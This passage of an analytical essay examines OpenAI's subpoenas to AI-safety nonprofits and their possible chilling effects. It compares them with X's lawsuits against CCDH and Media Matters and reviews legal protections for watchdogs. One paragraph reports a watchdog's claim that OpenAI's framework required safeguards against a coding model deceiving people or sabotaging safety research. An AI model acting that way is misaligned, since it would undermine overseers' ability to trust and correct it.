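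The Midas Project published its investigations through Model Republic. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published on 17 January, Johnston (2026) pointed to suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston named several of the influencers and suggested that someone had coordinated them. A group that had become afraid of lawsuits would probably have avoided this subject, especially if it was still uninsured.

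In February The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the law that Encode had sponsored, by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Such frameworks had been binding under SB 53 since January.

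OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in this one. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Calvin publicly sided with the group, writing that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

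California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the exchange did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law. But it was substantial monitoring work, because The Midas Project had compared OpenAI's promise with its conduct and got the company to explain the difference in public. Two people whom OpenAI had subpoenaed six months earlier were accusing it of an offence that could cost it millions of dollars, so the subpoenas had not silenced these two critics.

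Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until Newsom had signed the bill. He waited as a tactic to protect the bill, so his silence was not a chilling effect in the usual sense. But legislators and the public did not learn during the debate that OpenAI had demanded a sponsor's private files on the bill, and some of them might have wanted to know.

The subpoenas may also have slowed the groups down. The Midas Project published a lot in 2026, but Johnston might have published more if he had not spent part of the previous autumn dealing with lawyers and insurers. Bell, of the San Francisco Foundation, similarly complained that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from the restructuring. The effect on Ekō, LASST and the San Francisco Foundation is harder to judge because their later work on OpenAI has drawn less attention.

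### Encode's growth and the value of publicity

Encode grew quickly after the dispute. Goldman counted three full-time employees in October 2025. An undated Encode job advertisement from the first half of 2026, *Head of Operations / COO*, gives a headcount of seven and says the group expected to reach 20 within eighteen months. By that summer, Encode's website listed ten people. The figures are not quite comparable, because the website's list includes Revanur, the founder, who was still a student and not a full-time employee at the time of Goldman's count.

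The advertised salary was $170,000 to $200,000, more than twice The Midas Project's income in the year before the subpoenas. Since Encode can offer this much, it has recovered from any harm the subpoenas caused. Its new staff included Seve Christian, who had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, and Brian McGrail, a lawyer with litigation experience, so Calvin will have more help if another company subpoenas Encode.

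Publicity from the subpoenas may well have helped Encode, but there is no way to say how much of the growth came from it. Calvin's thread spread widely, well-known researchers defended him, and many people presumably heard of Encode for the first time. In April 2026 he was invited to speak at Harvard about SB 53, the RAISE Act and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring. But Encode had just helped pass the country's first major law on advanced AI, which is a good reason for funders to give money and for universities to send invitations. The advertisement mentions that law and the restructuring campaign but not the subpoenas.

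The Midas Project got much of the same attention as Encode, but there is no comparable sign of growth, though its later income and staffing are not publicly established. If publicity alone attracted funders, it should have helped a group with one employee at least as visibly as it helped Encode. Donors may have been more comfortable with a group that helps write laws than with one that investigates companies. Johnston had reported similar reluctance among donors before any subpoena arrived.

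### Critics who may have stayed silent

The groups that carried on are easy to find, but a small nonprofit that dropped a planned report after reading about Johnston's insurance trouble would leave no trace. Suppose 50 groups were considering criticising OpenAI in late 2025, and the company subpoenaed seven of them, all of which persisted. If 15 of the other 43 quietly changed their plans, the public record would look the same as if none had.

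The figure of seven may also be too low, because Field counted only nonprofits that had revealed their subpoenas. Lawyers do not normally file a subpoena with the court unless someone disputes it there, so an eighth group could have received one, complied and told nobody. Accounts of the affair would then omit the clearest case of intimidation.

The deterrent could also be strongest for people with the least at stake in the argument. Johnston had made monitoring AI companies his full-time job, but an academic considering signing an open letter, or a local charity asked to join a coalition, could avoid the risk by doing nothing and lose almost nothing.

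Several kinds of data could show whether this happened:

- **An anonymous survey of nonprofits.** Researchers could ask about particular decisions since August 2025, such as whether a group had dropped a report, declined to join a brief or paid a lawyer to check a publication. General questions about fear would be less useful, because people who are angry at OpenAI might exaggerate.
- **Amicus briefs.** A count could show whether fewer nonprofits filed against OpenAI after October 2025, compared with filings against other large technology companies.
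- **Insurance applications.** Brokers know which watchdogs asked for cover, what price they were offered and why insurers refused. Quotes from before and after the subpoenas would test Johnston's explanation directly.
- **Funders' records.** Foundations could disclose, without naming applicants, how often they rejected a proposal because of legal risk.
- **Approaches to sources.** Journalists and watchdogs could compare how many former employees agreed to talk before and after the subpoenas became public.

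Comparing groups that focus on OpenAI with similar groups that focus on Google or Meta over the same months would be a fairer test of the subpoenas' effect than counting criticism of OpenAI before and after them. A before-and-after count would be misleading because other events also affected the amount of criticism. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, less than three weeks after Calvin's thread, so letters and petitions against it would have stopped even without the subpoenas. SB 53 worked in the other direction, giving watchdogs new documents to examine from January 2026 and a new rule they could accuse companies of breaking.

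## How other watchdogs fared under legal attack, and what protects them

Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X, his social media company, have gone on for years, while OpenAI's dispute with the seven groups lasted months and apparently never reached a judge. The X lawsuits are therefore better evidence of how prolonged legal pressure affects a watchdog, though a subpoena alone would have less effect.

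### The Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies online hate speech. X sued it in July 2023 for using software to collect posts from the platform and publishing reports about the harmful ones. X said this broke its terms of service and was a "scare campaign" to drive advertisers away, Courthouse News reported. X also claimed that unknown people were funding and supporting CCDH, much as OpenAI later suspected that its own critics had hidden backers.

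CCDH used California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits brought to punish speech on public matters. Once the defendant shows that a claim arises from such speech, the plaintiff has to show that the claim has a realistic chance of success. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim, and the plaintiff normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

Judge Charles Breyer threw out X's case on 25 March 2024, eight months after X filed it (Breyer, 2024, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*). He found it "evident" that X had sued to silence and punish its critics, according to Reuters' *Musk's X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group*. The early dismissal probably spared CCDH years of demands for its internal files.

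X appealed, and EFF and other groups filed a brief supporting CCDH in autumn 2024. There appears to be no reported decision on the appeal. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X argues that it sued over the collection of its data, not over the reports, and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering. It would be bad for AI watchdogs if the second argument succeeded. The Midas Project, for example, investigates companies and campaigns against them, so it would lose protection if judges treated campaigning as a reason to discount the investigations.

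### Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, has fared much worse. On 16 November 2023 it reported that X was showing advertisements next to antisemitic posts, and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued within days. State and federal officials later made their own demands.

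| Opponent | Action | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Sued in federal court in Texas, November 2023 | Still in progress in April |
| X's subsidiaries | Sued in Ireland and Singapore | Free to continue since December 2025 |
| Attorney general of Texas | Demanded records, November 2023 | Blocked by a preliminary injunction that an appeals court upheld in 2025 |
| Attorney general of Missouri | Demanded records | Settled, after a judge had blocked the demand |
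| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demanded records, May 2025 | Demand withdrawn in April |

By July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). At that rate, roughly $25,000 a day, The Midas Project's entire income for the year before its subpoenas would have covered three days of fees.

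The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet citing the same report, put the cost of the state investigations at about $2 million. The FTC's demand was then two months old, so most of the $15 million was probably spent fighting X. The Advocate reported that Media Matters laid off staff, lost major donors and considered closing. Media Matters also tried to settle with Musk, but the talks collapsed when his side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution.

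Media Matters also cut back its work in response to the FTC's demand, according to sworn staff statements summarised in the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). It held back a story about conditions the FTC had placed on a merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. Staff also said that some former collaborators had stopped communicating with the group altogether and that fewer organisations invited it to join campaigns.

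Media Matters wanted a court order against the FTC, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm. But the trial judge believed the statements, and at that stage the FTC argued only that the group had brought the harm on itself. This is much firmer evidence of a chilling effect than anything known about the AI groups, whose partners mostly stood by them.

### Why CCDH got out sooner

The location of the two lawsuits probably explains much of the difference. X sued CCDH in California, where federal judges apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. It sued Media Matters in Texas, which also has an anti-SLAPP law, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in 2019 that the law does not apply in federal court.

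Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the Texas case in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he held that X could sue there partly because Media Matters had targeted companies based in the area, including AT&T. In September 2025 he again refused to move the case to California, according to Koenig's *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit* (2025). A company that does business nationwide can therefore often choose a court where its critic has less protection.

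In April 2025 a federal judge in California ordered X to stop its foreign lawsuits against Media Matters. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in December because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

The Texas case was due to go to a jury on 23 February 2026, according to a May 2025 schedule on PacerMonitor. The trial was evidently delayed, because in April 2026 a judge was still settling disputes over documents. He ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

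### X's demand for donors' names

X also asked Media Matters for the name and home address of every donor, with the date and amount of each gift. This went a little further than OpenAI's fifth request to Encode, which did not ask for addresses. In September 2024, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to comply. He accepted that the First Amendment probably protected the information, but held that the group had given up that protection by refusing to search for the documents and list them.

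The appeals court put his order on hold on 20 October 2024. In *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), three Fifth Circuit judges relied on Rule 26's proportionality test and avoided the constitutional question. They doubted that X needed to identify every donor, "big or small", to prove its claims, and noted that Musk had threatened to pursue "anyone funding that organization". Restricting the names to X's lawyers did not reassure them, because the trial judge had declined to issue a full protective order.

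The ruling suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to get Encode's full list of funders, even from a judge who was unsympathetic to associational privilege. Media Matters was a defendant, and courts generally require less disclosure from nonparties such as Encode. However, Encode's donors had less to fear than Media Matters' donors, since nobody at OpenAI had threatened to pursue them.

The Fifth Circuit did not rule out narrower questions. The judges agreed with O'Connor that Media Matters' communications with donors about X or Musk could be relevant, so long as they did not identify everyone. They were also puzzled that Media Matters had defied an order only to list what it was withholding. A small group that relies on privilege has to make such a list, tedious as it is, or risk losing the protection.

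### The government's demands

Media Matters did better against officials than against X, because the First Amendment forbids the government to retaliate against people for what they say. To win a retaliation claim, a group must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials took action that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action.

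Cause is usually the hardest of these to prove, but officials had been unusually open about their feelings. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson had spoken of investigating "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation". He then hired senior staff who had insulted Media Matters, including by calling it "scum of the earth". On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent the group a 16-page demand covering 20 categories of information, without the legally required explanation of what the agency was investigating.

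Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, less than two months after Media Matters sued. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order, with one judge dissenting. The majority stressed that the facts were presumably unique and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other organisations that track misinformation. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026), this followed the agency's settlement of what it called related claims against major advertisers. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC was afraid of losing its appeal, which the court had heard that month. Both could be true, but the settlement Media Matters announced on 4 May supports the group's account. In it, the FTC promised never to send Media Matters a substantially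 similar demand, which an agency would not need to do if it had simply finished an investigation.

These rulings would not have helped Encode much against OpenAI, because OpenAI is a private company. Also, nobody has found remarks by OpenAI's executives as revealing as those by the FTC's staff.

### How a subpoena to an outsider differs

A defendant in a lawsuit can lose money or be ordered to withdraw what it published. It cannot end the case by sending a letter, and if it fails to respond in court, it usually loses by default. If it does respond, it may spend years answering demands for documents. Encode and The Midas Project faced none of this because OpenAI made no legal claims against them.

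A government demand for records is closer to a subpoena. The FTC has to ask a judge to enforce its demands, as OpenAI would have had to do with its subpoenas. But an agency may be investigating the recipient itself and can later bring a case against it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which won the 2021 Supreme Court case on donor privacy, points out that recipients of FTC demands may not know what they are suspected of or whether they are the target. OpenAI's subpoenas also lost most of their force when discovery closed, about two months after Encode received its subpoena, whereas Media Matters faced the FTC's demand for eleven months.

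The D.C. Circuit recognised that a broad demand can do harm even while the sender delays going to court, perhaps forever. Encode's position was similar in this respect after it objected and OpenAI did not reply. It had avoided handing over its files, but no judge had ruled that it was right to refuse.

### Anti-SLAPP laws

Anti-SLAPP laws can save a watchdog most of the cost of a weak lawsuit, but they do little about subpoenas. California's law lets people strike "claims and counterclaims", according to the law firm Saul Ewing, and a subpoena is neither. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode but filed its counterclaims against Musk, so Encode had no claim to strike.

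Washington, DC, where Calvin seems to have received his subpoena, has a law that also covers some demands for people's identities. It applies only if the lawsuit itself arises from advocacy on a public issue, but Musk's suit was about promises OpenAI had allegedly made to him. The federal appeals court there ruled in 2015 that the law's procedure for dismissing cases does not apply in federal court.

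The Ninth Circuit weakened California's anti-SLAPP law on 9 October 2025, the day before Calvin published his thread. Until then, a defendant who lost an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court could appeal immediately. Now the defendant generally has to wait until the case ends, as *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) explains, but can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal from Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (2025) says the change "slightly diminishes" the value of these motions. It could be more serious for a group with one employee, which might have to pay for a whole lawsuit before anyone corrects a trial judge's mistake.

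A federal anti-SLAPP law could remove the advantage of suing in a place like Texas. It would help with subpoenas only if Congress wrote it to cover them, for example by letting an advocacy group recover its legal fees when a judge finds a demand for its internal files unjustified.

### Making the sender pay

Rule 45 already lets judges penalise lawyers who impose an undue burden on someone outside the case, but a small group may lose money by asking for sanctions. Suppose that objecting to a subpoena costs $4,000, as in the earlier example, and that a motion for sanctions costs another $8,000. If the judge grants the motion and awards everything, the group gets back $12,000. If the judge refuses, the group has lost $8,000 more than if it had not filed. The motion therefore makes financial sense only if the group has a better than two-in-three chance of winning.

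Those odds look optimistic, since even Chevron avoided sanctions in the Amazon Watch case. Rule 45 also protects against significant expense, but this mostly helps groups that a judge has ordered to comply. Encode successfully refused to comply, so it would have had no claim under that part.

OpenAI could have avoided this problem by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees, an option Grimmelmann raised. If all seven had complied in full at $58,000 each, OpenAI would have paid $406,000, less than a millionth of its value.

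Such an offer would not have made the company much more careful, though, because the sum was too small to matter to it, and it would not have protected anyone's confidential messages. A court rule requiring large companies to pay small nonparties' reasonable costs from the start would have the same limits, but groups would not have to win a motion first. The rule would need a cap so that subpoena recipients had no reason to run up the bill.

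### Free lawyers, defence funds and pooled insurance

Free legal help is the most useful protection against a subpoena, because a few hours of advice can keep a recipient from making the serious mistake of complying in full without knowing they can object.

Free-speech organisations take on such work. EFF did so in the Chevron dispute, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression is representing NewsGuard, one of the other groups the FTC targeted, according to the foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). But they cannot take every case and are likely to prefer ones that could set a precedent, which a routine objection letter for an obscure nonprofit would not. Large law firms have lawyers available, but some of these firms work for AI companies and would have a conflict of interest.

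A legal defence fund could fill the gap by paying for a lawyer whom watchdogs can call. There is no public sign that anyone has set up such a fund, or a shared insurance policy, specifically for AI watchdogs since October 2025. The nearest thing is the small online fundraiser for The Midas Project and LASST.

Pooled insurance would spread the cost among several groups. If 20 watchdogs each paid $5,000 a year into a common fund, they would have $100,000 a year. That could pay for objections by all seven groups OpenAI subpoenaed, at $4,000 each, with $72,000 left over. But $100,000 could not have paid for two of them to comply in full, and it would have covered only four days of Media Matters' legal bills.

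Insurance also works best when members suffer losses at different times. AI watchdogs criticise the same few companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed seven groups within a few months, so many members could need money at once. Such a pool would need a large donor or a commercial insurer to cover the worst cases. Without one, it should offer only early legal advice and tell its members about that limit.

Even a modest pool might have helped Johnston, whom every insurer had turned down. An insurer may be more willing to cover a group if a lawyer checks its reports before publication and someone else pays the first few thousand dollars of any claim. Nobody has tested this with AI watchdogs, and an insurer worried about a dispute with OpenAI might still refuse.

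### Sensitive records and sources

A group can limit what it can be made to hand over by keeping fewer records. The Midas Project, for instance, could delete the contact details of people who sign its open letters once it has confirmed that the signers are real.

A group has to adopt this as a regular policy before any trouble starts. Once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit against it, it must preserve the relevant evidence, and it must also preserve any documents that someone has subpoenaed. If it deletes either after that, a judge can punish it, and in serious cases the deletion may be a crime. A watchdog about to publish an accusation against a company also needs its notes to defend itself if the company sues for defamation.

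Keeping fewer records can also make the work worse. Media Matters' staff avoided creating material they might have to surrender, and the D.C. Circuit treated this as part of the harm they had suffered. This protection is therefore best used for personal details that the group does not need, rather than for the evidence behind its findings.

SB 53 offers watchdogs little protection. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They do not cover Encode or The Midas Project, or an employee who reports only to those groups. Other laws might protect that employee, but a watchdog would do well to suggest that the employee speak to a lawyer and also report to the attorney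 general.

### Publishing the names of funders

Groups can make suspicions about their funding less plausible by publishing its sources. This costs almost nothing, and it would strengthen an objection under Rule 26. If a group already lists its main funders and the size of their grants, a company has to explain what it would gain from the remaining funding records.

The protection is only partial. FLI had publicly announced its grant to Encode, but OpenAI still issued its subpoena. Publishing every name can also put donors at risk, as Musk's threat to pursue Media Matters' funders shows. Even CharityWatch, a charity rater that favours transparency, warned that forcing watchdogs to hand over donor lists could discourage work across the nonprofit sector.

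A sensible compromise would be to publish institutional grants and large gifts, leave small donors anonymous, and state whether any money came from AI companies or their leaders. CANI, which gave reporters only an incomplete list, would have benefited most from this.

### Front groups

Stronger protection for watchdogs could also protect a front group that a competitor secretly funds. This objection is serious, because the facts about CANI show that outsiders cannot always tell a front group from an independent one. But X also claimed that CCDH had hidden backers, and Breyer still found that X had sued to punish speech. If suspicion of secret funding were enough to get access to a group's files, any company could use it against its critics.

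Most of these protections do not conceal who funds a group. Free lawyers, defence funds and insurance help a group answer a demand, but a judge can still order it to disclose a payment. Anti-SLAPP laws end weak lawsuits regardless of who funds the defendant. Donor privacy is the main protection that can conceal funding, and it is not absolute. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in the Media Matters case that a litigant should be able to get sensitive information about donors if it shows a heightened need. Good evidence that a competitor was behind a group would help show that need.

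Two narrower remedies could address much of the remaining problem. One is to have a judge review subpoenas to advocacy groups before they go out. After Calvin's thread, an online commenter suggested an order barring OpenAI from subpoenaing more nonprofits in the Musk case without the court's approval. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain to a judge why it wanted Encode's documents on SB 53, and would probably have dropped the request or lost.

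Prior review has drawbacks. Judges are busy, and a dishonest group might use the delay to hide or destroy evidence. The judge would also hear only from the company unless the group could reply, which would mean paying a lawyer after all. It would make sense to require review only for the most sensitive demands, such as those for donor lists, legislative work or contacts with sources. A company could still send simple questions about a competitor without review.

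The other remedy is to limit required disclosure to ties with named competitors. OpenAI could have asked each group for a sworn answer about money or instructions from Musk. An honest group could answer in a page, but a front group would have to admit the link or lie and risk prosecution if Musk's records later contradicted its answer.

If Musk's money reached a group through another charity, the group might not know, but its donor list would not show it either. So OpenAI would have learned little more about Musk from a full donor list than from a sworn answer, and the list would have exposed every other donor.

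The narrow question would not cover some of Ann O'Leary's concerns, such as a donor who owned shares in Anthropic. But that kind of conflict had little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and she could raise it with California's political disclosure agency instead.
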